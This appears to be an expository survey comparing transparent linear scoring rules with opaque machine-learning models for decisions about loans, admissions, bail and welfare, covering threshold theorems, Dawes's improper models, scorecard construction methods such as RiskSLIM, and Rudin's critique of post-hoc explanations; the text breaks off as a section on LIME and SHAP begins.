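# Linear decision rules for selecting people: transparency, contestability and accuracy compared with opaque models

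## How a linear rule selects people

An institution using a linear decision rule records a few facts about each applicant, multiplies each fact by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Applicants who reach the cut-off get the loan, university place or benefit. Institutions can now also use far more complex statistical models, which often predict a little better, but nobody can work through them by hand. Many people argue that a linear rule is still the better choice for decisions that seriously affect someone's life, because that person can inspect the rule, check the sum and dispute it. Others reply that the simple rule is less accurate, that applicants will game it once they know it, or that few of them can make much sense of a formula anyway.

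The debate mostly concerns four settings. Lenders compare credit scores with a cut-off before they grant a loan. Universities rank applicants by grades and test results and admit from the top. Courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide which defendants to release before trial, where a high score counts against the defendant. Welfare agencies score claimants to decide who receives help or which claims to investigate.

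### The formula

A feature is one recorded fact about a person that enters the decision, such as a grade average or a missed payment. A weight is the number by which the institution multiplies that feature. With features x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the institution selects the person if the score is at least t, the threshold.

Take an invented college bursary. The college multiplies the grade average (out of 10) by 3, adds 2 times the attendance decile (10 for the tenth of students who attend most, 1 for the tenth who attend least), and subtracts 4 for every failed course. Anyone with 40 points or more wins. One applicant has a grade average of 9, is in the eighth attendance decile and has failed one course:

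| Feature | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Attendance decile | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Failed courses | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | | 39 |

The college rejects this applicant for being one point short. A scorecard is a linear rule written as a table of points, usually in whole numbers.

"Linear" means that a given change in one feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. A failed course lowers the score by 4 points whether the student always attends or never does, and two more attendance deciles always make up for one failure. If the college stopped counting failed courses for students in the top attendance decile, the rule would no longer be linear in these three features. The college could make it linear again by adding a fourth feature, "failed courses while in the top decile", with a weight of +4. Designers add features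 like this quite often, and each one makes the table longer and harder to read.

Real rules can be just as short. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes university admissions in Chile, where each degree programme announces its own weights for school grades and standardised tests. One engineering school gives 30% to grades, 45% to mathematics, 15% to natural sciences and 10% to language. The same university's law school gives 40% to grades, 25% each to language and human sciences, and 10% to mathematics.

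### Fixed thresholds and limited places

The bursary has a threshold of 40 whoever applies. The Chilean engineering school instead has a set number of places, ranks the applicants by score and admits from the top until the places run out. Computer scientists call this top-k selection, where k is the number of places. The threshold is the score of the last person admitted, so it changes from year to year with the strength of the applicants. If the college awarded its bursaries this way, with money for fifty, and the fiftieth-ranked applicant scored 43, an applicant with 41 would not get one, though 41 would be enough under the fixed rule.

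Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, make the same distinction between a fixed threshold and a fixed selection rate, and show that it matters when judging how well a rule works. They vary the amount of random error in each person's assessment and examine the true quality of those selected. With a fixed selection rate, less error never lowers the average quality of the selected group. With a fixed threshold, more error can raise that average, even though the rule is making more serious mistakes, because errors near the threshold exclude people who deserved to pass but were weaker than the typical person selected. When errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the average can rise this way only if an error-free rule would select more than about 80% of people. A lender that accepts nearly everyone therefore should not judge its scoring by the average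 quality of its borrowers alone.

When places are limited, one applicant's result also depends on the others'. If the college finds that it recorded a failed course by mistake, it can raise the score of the applicant in the example above from 39 to 43 and pay one more bursary. A university with a full class would have to displace somebody or find an extra place. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) models admissions, hiring and promotion as the selection of a fixed top fraction by a linear score, and observes that true outcomes are typically unavailable in these settings. Without them, the designer's score defines who counts as a top candidate.

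### From a score to a probability

A committee can choose weights by judgement, or a statistician can estimate them from past cases. The standard method for the second approach is logistic regression, which fits a linear score to past yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether earlier bursary holders finished their courses. It finds the weights under which the recorded outcomes would have been most likely. It then turns each person's total, z, into a probability:

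p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This curve rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of a stretched S. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a higher total always gives a higher probability.

Because the curve only ever rises, a cut-off on the probability is a cut-off on the linear score. The probability is at least c exactly when z is at least ln(c / (1 − c)). Suppose the college fitted such a model and got

z = 0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × attendance decile − 0.8 × failed courses − 8.

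These are the bursary weights divided by five, with the threshold of 40, also divided by five, subtracted at the end. The refused applicant has z = −0.2, which gives a probability of 45%. A college that funds everyone with at least a 50% chance is therefore using the same 40-point rule. If it required a 60% chance, the threshold would rise to about 42 points.

The effect of one point on the probability depends on the starting score. Dropping from 40 points to 39 lowers the probability by five percentage points, while dropping from 50 to 49 lowers it by about two. Someone reading the weights can tell exactly how many points a failed course deducts, but needs the person's starting score to work out the change in probability.

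### Black boxes and how to compare them

The main rivals to linear rules on tabular data are gradient boosting and tabular foundation models. Gradient boosting uses decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant failed a course? is attendance below the fifth decile?) that end in a number. It builds one small tree, then adds hundreds more, each correcting the remaining errors, and sums them all to get the final score. Because each tree combines several questions, a failed course can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Gradient boosting was long the strongest method on tabular data. Tabular foundation models are more recent. They are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. A user supplies a new table of past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts the outcomes for new people without being fitted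 to that table.

People call a model a black box if it is too complex for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A boosted model may be too complex to follow even if the owner publishes every tree, while the bursary formula would be a black box if the college refused to show it to anyone. Credit scores are an example of secrecy. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes the FICO scores that American lenders use as "a proprietary classifier". Publishing a model ends the secrecy, but dealing with complexity requires either an interpretable model, restricted in form so that people can follow it, or a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards.

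Researchers mostly compare linear rules with black boxes using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Say that two past bursary holders who finished had scores of 45 and 39, and two who dropped out had 41 and 30. The finisher scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a finisher and a dropout, so the AUC is 75%. A perfect score has an AUC of 100% and an uninformative one has 50%, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes. Real values in this field can be modest. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues tried to predict which Danish students would complete their degrees, and a ranking by grade average and study programme reached 64.6%.

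AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so turning a linear score into a probability or moving the cut-off does not change it. This makes AUC convenient, but it does not show how many mistakes a rule makes at the cut-off an institution uses.

### Cutting a score and making a score

Much of the literature conflates threshold policies with linear rules. A threshold policy accepts everyone whose score lies above some point and refuses everyone below it, whether the score comes from a sum, a neural network or an interviewer's gut feeling. A linear rule is a threshold policy whose score must be a weighted sum. If the college replaced its formula with a boosted model and funded everyone to whom the model gave at least a 50% chance, it would still be using a threshold policy but no longer a linear rule.

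*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats threshold-setting as a problem on its own. It takes a fixed risk model and sets the cutoff on its scores so as to miss few high-risk cases, limit disparities between groups and stay within a hard limit on capacity. The same approach would work with any well-calibrated model. Nielsen and colleagues make a similar point about Denmark: all their models, from logistic regression to a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), produce scores that can rank applicants, so an admissions system could use any of them equally well.

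The distinction matters because threshold policies have strong mathematical support, and it is tempting to borrow that support for linear rules. The best-known version is in Liu and colleagues. They imagine a bank that sees one score x for each person. People with score x repay with probability ρ(x), and the bank's expected gain from lending to them is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋ the (negative) result of a default. The bank may use any policy it likes, including odd ones that lend to half the people at one score and a tenth of those at another. Liu and colleagues then prove that if u(x) rises with x, the bank can replace any such policy with a threshold policy that makes the same number of loans and earns at least as much. If the expected change in borrowers' own scores also rises with x, the borrowers as a group do at least as well too.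 (People exactly at the threshold may have to draw lots.)

The result rests on swapping applicants. If the bank refuses someone with a score of 700 and lends to someone with 650, swapping the two raises its expected profit without changing the number of loans. The bank can keep swapping until nobody it refuses has a higher score than anybody it accepts, which gives it a threshold policy.

The gain from a successful selection and the loss from a failed one then determine the threshold. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use an example where a success is worth 1 and a failure loses 0.5. If p is a person's chance of success, the expected gain from selecting them is p − 0.5(1 − p), so the decision-maker should select everyone whose chance of success is above one third. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that threshold rules for pretrial detention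 stay optimal under several fairness constraints, although the threshold may then have to differ by race.

These proofs do not require a linear score, so the theorem applies equally to the bursary score and the output of a black box. Liu and colleagues take x as given, "an abstract quantity" that sums up how suitable a person is, and do not examine how it was calculated. Their simulation uses about 300,000 credit scores from 2003, which came from a proprietary formula. They also concede that in college admissions a single number may not capture enough about a student.

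If anything, the result favours opaque models. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists as a key condition that the score be a good approximation of the true probability of success. An institution that cared only about its expected gain would therefore look for the most accurate score and apply a threshold to it. Using a linear score needs a separate argument, and Mathioudakis and colleagues give the relevant condition. The best possible admission score is each applicant's expected performance, so a weighted sum is optimal if expected performance is itself a weighted sum of the features. It is also optimal if expected performance is an increasing function of such a sum, as in logistic regression, because the applicants' ranking stays the same. They use a linear score for their Chilean engineering students and support this choice with the score's correlation with first-year grades.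 That is rather weak evidence, because the correlation shows that the weighted sum carries information, but a more flexible score might still have ranked the students better.

Selecting everyone above a cut-off is not always the best rule. Wilms and Heitz search over all possible decision rules for the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's gain and fairness between groups. The best rule always applies a threshold to the probability of success, set separately for each group, whatever technique the designer used. But under some fairness measures, the rule for a group selects the people *below* the cut-off, and so prefers those less likely to succeed. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, find other exceptions when people can change their behaviour in response to the rule. A designer who wants only accuracy may then do best by rewarding low scores, because this discourages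 the behaviour in question and so changes the population being classified. If people can also cheat, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores. The proofs for ordinary thresholds hold when people do not change their scores in order to pass.

### The argument from transparency

Researchers who prefer linear rules in admissions usually cite transparency. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, study rules that apply one formula to every applicant. They consider these rules well suited to college admissions, "where transparent and easily interpretable decision rules are preferable". They call them threshold policies but define them using a logistic regression on the applicant's features. The rules are linear because this regression reduces to a cut-off on a weighted sum.

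In experiments that simulated 200 applicants from Norwegian data, a faculty chose either with a single formula based on four kinds of school points or person by person. The single formula did much worse by the faculty's own standard. But the faculty wanted good results across three different courses, so an applicant's value depended on who else got in, and no formula that scores people one at a time can fully account for that. The gap reflects the effect of judging everyone by one formula, not how much worse a linear score performs than a boosted one.

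In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) call threshold policies desirable because "they offer simplicity and interpretability". In their model each person arrives with a single ready-made number, such as a credit score, so only the last step, comparing that number with the threshold, is simple. A borrower who learns that the bank required 620 and that the file showed 612 knows how the bank used the score but not how it was calculated. If transparency is the reason for preferring a rule, the calculation of the score has to be transparent too.

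Nielsen and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. Transparent and explainable models are "generally favored", they write, because they improve trust, accountability and ease of use, and because people can contest them more easily. They cite earlier work for this. Their own study measures how well models predict, how evenly they perform across groups and what they would be worth to the Danish treasury, and does not test whether any student would understand or dispute a decision better. That leaves the case for linear rules resting on a chain of premises, most of which one can check separately:

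1. A few simple weights can predict well enough to be worth using.
2. A rule that people can follow directly serves them better than an explanation of a black box.
3. The people affected can in fact read the formula and apply it to themselves.
4. Institutions will publish the formula, its inputs and its purpose.
5. Knowing the rule helps a refused applicant to get an error corrected, or to see what to change.
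6. Applicants will not game a published rule so heavily that the score stops being useful.
7. The loss of accuracy compared with a black box is small.
8. The rule treats groups no worse than a black box would.
9. The law requires this kind of openness, or at least favours it.

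## Building a score from a few simple weights

Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, trace scorecards back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for predicting parole violations. Burgess gave every feature the same weight, and some designers still do. Others estimate the weights by regression and round them, or use a computer to search for the best scorecard with small whole-number weights.

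### Equal and random weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to make its predictions as accurate as possible, as in regression, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, including by guesswork. Improper models predicted better than experts, and sometimes better than regression.

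In 1969, faculty members in Dawes's department at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three features known at admission: the score on the GRE, a standardised test; the undergraduate grade average; and the selectivity of the student's college. Realistic applicants had GRE scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so if he had added the raw numbers, grades would have had almost no effect on the total. Dawes therefore standardised each feature first, expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average.

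The plain sum of the three standardised features had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A sum using regression weights, estimated on half the students and tested on the rest, had a correlation of 0.38. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the students.

Dawes and a co-author had compared the same approaches in five studies. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome:

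| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
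| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Researchers modeled a judge by running a regression on the judge's own ratings, then used the resulting formula in the judge's place. Dawes and a co-author drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study from a bell curve. They fixed only the signs in advance, so that a better grade could never count against anyone.

The formulas beat the judges they imitated in all five studies, but random weights did about as well as the formulas. The judges' views on how much each feature should count therefore added little once the signs were right. This counts against the earlier explanation, given by Dawes and other psychologists, that a formula does better because it captures a judge's policy and removes the inconsistency.

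Equal weights beat regression on new cases in three of the four available comparisons. The exception was the psychiatric study, by far the largest, with 861 patients and eleven test scores for each. The grades came from only 90 students, with ten features each. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature to beat equal weights on new people. A small college could therefore reasonably use equal weights, but a lender with records of a hundred thousand old loans would be discarding information by doing so.

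The five rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because two of them concern the same 90 students and the last is artificial. There, experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Although this formula is not linear, a plain sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the values it produced.

Even the good results in the other rows leave most of the differences between people unexplained. A dean told Dawes that the formula's scores correlated only 0.4 with later ratings and the committee's 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variance and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown that the remaining 84% could be predicted. This is a fair reply if the university has to choose somebody. It is less helpful when an institution could decide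 not to score people, such as a welfare agency choosing which claimants to investigate.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

A score's weights can be quite far from the best ones before its predictions get noticeably worse. Researchers call this the flat maximum because a plot of predictive accuracy against the weights is nearly flat over a broad area around its peak.

Two committees might score applicants on two standardised, uncorrelated features, X and Y, one using X + 2Y and the other 2X + Y. They disagree by a factor of four about the features' relative importance, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as two school grades might, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Applicants who are strong on one feature then tend to be strong on the other, so it hardly matters which one a committee favours.

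The signs of the weights matter more than their exact sizes. The scores X + 2Y and X − 2Y have a correlation of −0.60 when the features are uncorrelated, so a committee that gets one sign wrong can end up preferring the weaker applicants. The sizes of the weights also matter more when the features are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y drops to 0.50. Grades and test scores are often negatively correlated among admitted students, because an applicant with poor grades gets in only with a very good test score. Dawes mentions this problem. As a result, the choice of weights matters most among the people for whom a university has outcomes.

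Linear models also need features for which a higher value means a better outcome, whatever the values of the other features. Dawes thinks that experts are good at finding such features and bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

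Sometimes one good feature is enough. In a study of 60 firms, loan officers judged which ones would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average. Formulas that imitated the officers scored 72%, but did better than the officers after another researcher rescaled the inputs. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

### Select, regress and round

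Equal weights cannot express that three missed court dates are worse than one. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, give a recipe that lets weights differ but keeps them small enough for mental arithmetic. The designer first turns the features into yes-or-no questions, for example by cutting a continuous feature into low, medium and high. The designer also picks two numbers: k, the most features the rule may use, and M, the largest weight it may give. Then there are three steps:

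1. Select. Start with no features and add the one that improves the fit most, then the next, until there are k. The measure of fit includes a penalty for extra features.
2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression to those k features alone. Jung and colleagues use a version called the lasso, which shrinks the weights and can set weak ones to zero.
3. Round. Divide each fitted weight by the largest one (ignoring signs), multiply by M and round to the nearest whole number.

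If the regression gives feature j the weight βⱼ, its points are

wⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / max|β|).

Suppose the college from the earlier example has records of past bursary holders and wants to predict who will finish their course. It chooses k = 4 and M = 3, and the regression gives these (invented) weights:

| Feature | Fitted weight | Weight × 3 / 1.30 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average of 8 or more | 1.30 | 3.00 | 3 |
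| Attendance in the top three deciles | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1 |
| At least one failed course | −0.85 | −1.96 | −2 |
| Lives more than an hour away | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |

Distance rounds to zero, which leaves three questions. The applicant with a grade average of 9, attendance in the eighth decile and one failed course now gets 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 points. With M = 1, attendance would also round to zero, and the rule would be one point for good grades minus one for any failure.

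Jung and colleagues tried the recipe on bail decisions and on 21 public data sets covering matters such as credit applications, heart disease, poisonous mushrooms and chess endgames. They left out tasks that a person could not plausibly learn from the given features, such as recognising images from pixels. On the public data sets, rules with five features and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 87%. Logistic regression did about as well using all the available features, an average of 20 per data set. A random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, reached 92%.

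The paper describes that gap as smaller than one might have expected, but the simple rule still ranked 13 pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with 8 for the random forest. Every linear model did badly on one of the chess data sets, because the outcome does not follow from adding up features of the position.

Jung and colleagues count a feature with several categories once, although each category gets its own points, so a scorecard with five features can be fairly long. Their five-feature scorecard for German loan applicants has thirteen lines with points. In a test on 100 applicants, it reached an AUC of 78%, against 80% for a random forest with all 20 features.

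Rounding itself cost less than one percentage point of AUC. Jung and colleagues explain this with a small theorem that works like a modern version of the flat maximum. They treat the simple score as the full model's score plus random noise, and assume that the scores of positive cases and of negative cases each follow a bell curve with the same spread. Then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ)),

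where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. With a full AUC of 90% and γ = 0.5, the simple rule still reaches 85%. The average γ in the 21 data sets was 0.22, which would bring 90% down to about 88%. The full model in this calculation is itself a logistic regression, so the theorem explains why simplifying a linear score is cheap and has no bearing on the gap between linear scores and random forests.

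### The bail study

The most detailed test covered 165,000 people charged with non-violent offences in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. A judge either released each defendant without conditions or set bail, which often meant jail because the defendant could not pay. The only legally relevant question in that jurisdiction was whether the defendant would return to court. Judges released 69% without bail, and 13% of all defendants later missed a court date.

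Jung and colleagues built a scorecard from just two features:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

Under the rule, a judge would release everyone with a score below 3.5. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date scores 4 and would have to post bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 3 and would be released.

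They estimate that this rule would release 79% of defendants without bail and that 13.0% would miss court, compared with 13.3% under the judges. Judges would therefore set bail for about a third fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The two-feature rule performed almost identically to a random forest using all 64 available features. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some threshold on the statistical scores would have released more people than the judge did, with fewer of them missing court.

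A large part of the problem was that judges were inconsistent. Some released over 90% of defendants and others about half. Together, they released 56% of the 18-to-20-year-olds who had missed two or more court dates, and 52% of the over-50s who had missed one. The scorecard gives the younger group 6 points and the older group 2.

These estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Jung and colleagues split the cases into three parts. They built the rules on the first part and used the second to fit a model of how likely each defendant was to miss court if released and if given bail. They then applied the rules to the third part, counting what actually happened when a rule agreed with the judge and using the model's estimate when it didn't.

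This works only if the records contain everything relevant that the judge saw. A judge might set bail because a defendant seems likely to run, without that impression being recorded in the data. The model would then underestimate the risk of releasing that person. Jung and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases, and the rate of missed court dates stayed around 12–14%, even for judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where few outcomes had to be estimated. They also calculated the effect of a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. It typically moved the estimates by half a percentage point, and a trait that tripled the odds moved them by about one point.

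These checks make it unlikely that hidden information explains the rule's whole advantage over the judges. But the comparison assumes that a court would follow the rule every time. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that judges do not apply risk scores consistently, so a court that only gave its judges the scorecard might gain much less.

### Searching for the best scorecard

Rounding takes weights that were best as decimals and hopes that the nearest whole numbers are good too. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, look for the best whole-number weights directly. They had earlier developed a method called SLIM, which looks for the scorecard that makes the fewest mistakes at one threshold, with a penalty for each feature. Their later method, RiskSLIM, produces a score that also yields probabilities. It chooses the weights that minimise

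(1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features used),

where sᵢ is person i's score including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened to that person and −1 if it did not. The weights must be whole numbers in a small range such as −5 to 5.

The first term is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what happened. If the model gave an event an 80% chance and the event occurred, the loss is 0.22; if it gave the event a 20% chance, the loss is 1.61. The number C is the penalty for each feature the model uses, so a feature is dropped if removing it raises the average loss by less than C.

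With decimal weights and no penalty per feature, a computer can easily find the best weights by adjusting them gradually until the loss stops falling. Whole-number weights can't be adjusted gradually. One of Ustun and Rudin's data sets has 113 candidate features, which allow about 14 trillion different scorecards with exactly five features and weights from −5 to 5, even before choosing the constant. The whole-number problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), a survey, adds that solvers for logistic loss are less mature than those for the squared errors of ordinary regression.

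RiskSLIM makes the search manageable by ruling out large regions at once. The solver replaces the curved loss with straight lines that never lie above it, which quickly gives a limit on how good any scorecard in a region could be. If that limit is worse than the best scorecard found so far, the solver discards the whole region. Otherwise it splits the region and continues. When no remaining region could contain a better scorecard, the solver has proved that the one it has is the best, and this proof is the certificate of optimality. If time runs out first, the user gets the best scorecard so far and a limit on how much better another could be. After 20 minutes, Ustun and Rudin had certified scorecards for breast cancer and for poisonous mushrooms. For predicting high incomes from census records, they could not rule out a scorecard whose objective was up to 9.7% lower.

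A certificate is useful mainly when a scorecard predicts badly. If the college insists on three features, the certificate shows that no one could have built a better scorecard within that limit, so the college has to allow more features or collect better ones. The certificate covers only the past cases, the candidate features and the measure of fit that the college supplied, so it does not prove that the rule is fair or will work next year.

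Users can also add their own requirements, for example that the scorecard contain at most three age limits, or that one group's rate of positive predictions be at least 80% of another's. They can solve the problem with and without a requirement to see how much it reduces accuracy. Such requirements are hard to meet by rounding, since a rule that meets one before rounding may break it afterwards.

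Rudin and Ustun used RiskSLIM on 22,530 records to predict whether released prisoners would be arrested within three years. The scorecard gives one point each for at least two earlier arrests, at least five earlier arrests, any arrest under a local ordinance, and an age of 18 to 24. It deducts one point for an age of 40 or more. The predicted risk rises from 12% at −1 points to 95% at 4. The scorecard's AUC is about 70%, which Rudin and Ustun say is in line with the best machine-learning models on these data.

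### When rounding goes wrong

Rudin and Ustun warn strongly against rounding, whereas Jung and colleagues found that it loses almost no accuracy. If a designer rounds without rescaling, every weight below 0.5 becomes zero, and the model can lose several features that are weak individually but matter together. In Ustun and Rudin's test on the mushroom data, plain rounding produced a model with one feature and an AUC of 89%, while RiskSLIM used five features and reached 99%.

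Rescaling, as in select-regress-and-round, avoids most of that but distorts the probabilities. In the bursary example it multiplied every weight by 2.3. Under the fitted weights, the applicant's odds of finishing are 2.7 times those of someone who answers no to everything. If the college put the applicant's 2 points straight into the logistic formula, the ratio would come out as 7.4. Ustun and Rudin measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk. For breast cancer it was 16% with rescaled rounding and 5% with RiskSLIM, and the AUC was practically the same. For incomes rescaled rounding was worse on both measures, with a gap of 20% against 3% and an AUC of 81% against 85%.

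Jung and colleagues avoid the inflated probabilities by looking up how often the outcome occurred among past cases with the same number of points, instead of using the formula. They also compared their recipe with SLIM, which they allowed to run for up to six hours per model. Both classified 86% of cases correctly on average, and the results were nearly identical even on the seven data sets where SLIM found the best possible solution.

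An institution that only needs to rank people and set a cutoff can therefore probably round the weights, provided it rescales them and checks the result against the unrounded model. The exact search is worth doing if the scorecard must meet firm requirements, or if someone might later ask whether a better scorecard of the same size existed.

### Newer methods

Recent work mostly changes what the computer optimises or which questions it may use. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) chooses whole-number weights that maximise net benefit, which is the share of people correctly flagged minus a weighted share of people wrongly flagged. The weight on false alarms depends on the threshold for acting. If a doctor treats everyone with a risk of at least 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct one. *Buffered AUC maximization for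 scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions and maximises a stand-in for AUC, which suits cases where only the ranking matters.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses gradient boosting, which normally produces opaque models, to build short tables of points. This lets the points follow nonlinear patterns, such as high risk for both the very young and the very old. On classification tasks, the scores had competitive accuracy and needed 60% fewer lines on average than those of AutoScore, an established method.

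*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) cites Dawes and returns to equal weights. Every question is worth one point, so all the effort goes into finding good questions. A language model proposes candidates, such as whether a patient's lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years. A program then discards questions that predict poorly or duplicate others, and a second language model removes those that make no medical sense. Finally, a language model proposes short checklists, and the program keeps the one that does best on held-out patients.

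Across eight hospital prediction tasks, these checklists had an average AUC of 71%, compared with 66% for RiskSLIM, 68% for its faster, approximate successor FasterRisk, and 72% for ordinary logistic regression. A language model that wrote the checklist without checking it against data reached 59%. Unlike RiskSLIM, the method cannot guarantee that no better checklist exists. Its results still support Dawes's view that finding the right questions matters more than weighting them, at least in medicine, where raw records contain many measurements that nobody has yet turned into usable questions.

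### What people still have to choose

With any of these methods, someone still has to choose which outcome to predict. Rudin and Ustun's scorecard predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Dawes would have liked to select graduate students for success over a whole career, but nobody could measure that until twenty years later, so the studies used grades and faculty ratings.

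Sometimes there is no outcome to fit, and the weights express priorities. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest score.

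People also decide which features a rule may use. When Jung and colleagues let the computer choose five features for bail, the resulting scorecard added 3 points for unstable housing and between −3 and 2 points depending on the type of defence lawyer, which is presumably related to money. Both features may well predict missed court dates. After talking to the prosecutors, the researchers kept only age and earlier missed dates, which people generally accept as grounds for such a decision. The rule still matched the random forest. The flat maximum often allows such choices, because many scorecards predict almost equally well. This freedom can also be misused. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) shows how to search among nearly equally accurate scorecards for the one that most favours a particular group.

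The data usually reflect earlier decisions. Jung and colleagues could fit their bail scorecard only to defendants judges had released, just as a lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan. If the people accepted differ from those refused in ways the records do not show, the weights may be wrong for applicants the institution used to refuse.

Somebody also has to set the threshold. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the bail study, used the same two features with points up to 10 and a threshold of 10.5. It estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants and that 13.6% would miss court, compared with 79% and 13.0% in the final version. For every 1,000 defendants, the earlier rule would spare about 50 more people bail and lead to about six more missing court, a trade-off for the court to judge.

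## Interpretable models and explanations of black boxes

A bank with good records could build a scorecard, or it could let a boosted model decide and then use a second method to list the features that counted most against each refused applicant. If applicants could rely on these lists, the bank would have much less reason to give up the boosted model.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues that they cannot. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

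1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If it matched the black box everywhere, the institution could use the explanation to decide and throw the black box away. An explanation that does not replace the black box must therefore differ from it for some people.
2. The person judged cannot tell whether they are one of those people.
3. Even if the explanation gives the same results, it may use different features to reach them.
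4. For most high-stakes decisions, somebody can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

Institutions should therefore use the interpretable model, which needs no second model to explain it.

Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If a bank sent 1,000 refusal letters based on it, about 100 would misdescribe the decision, and no recipient would know whether theirs was one of them. The fourth step depends on how much accuracy institutions lose by switching, which is disputed. Rudin is optimistic because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to follow.

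The argument applies only to decisions with serious consequences. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) see little need for interpretable models in advertising, or in tasks where a person can easily check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The best-known explanation methods for tabular data are LIME and SHAP. Both require only that someone can run the black box on new inputs.

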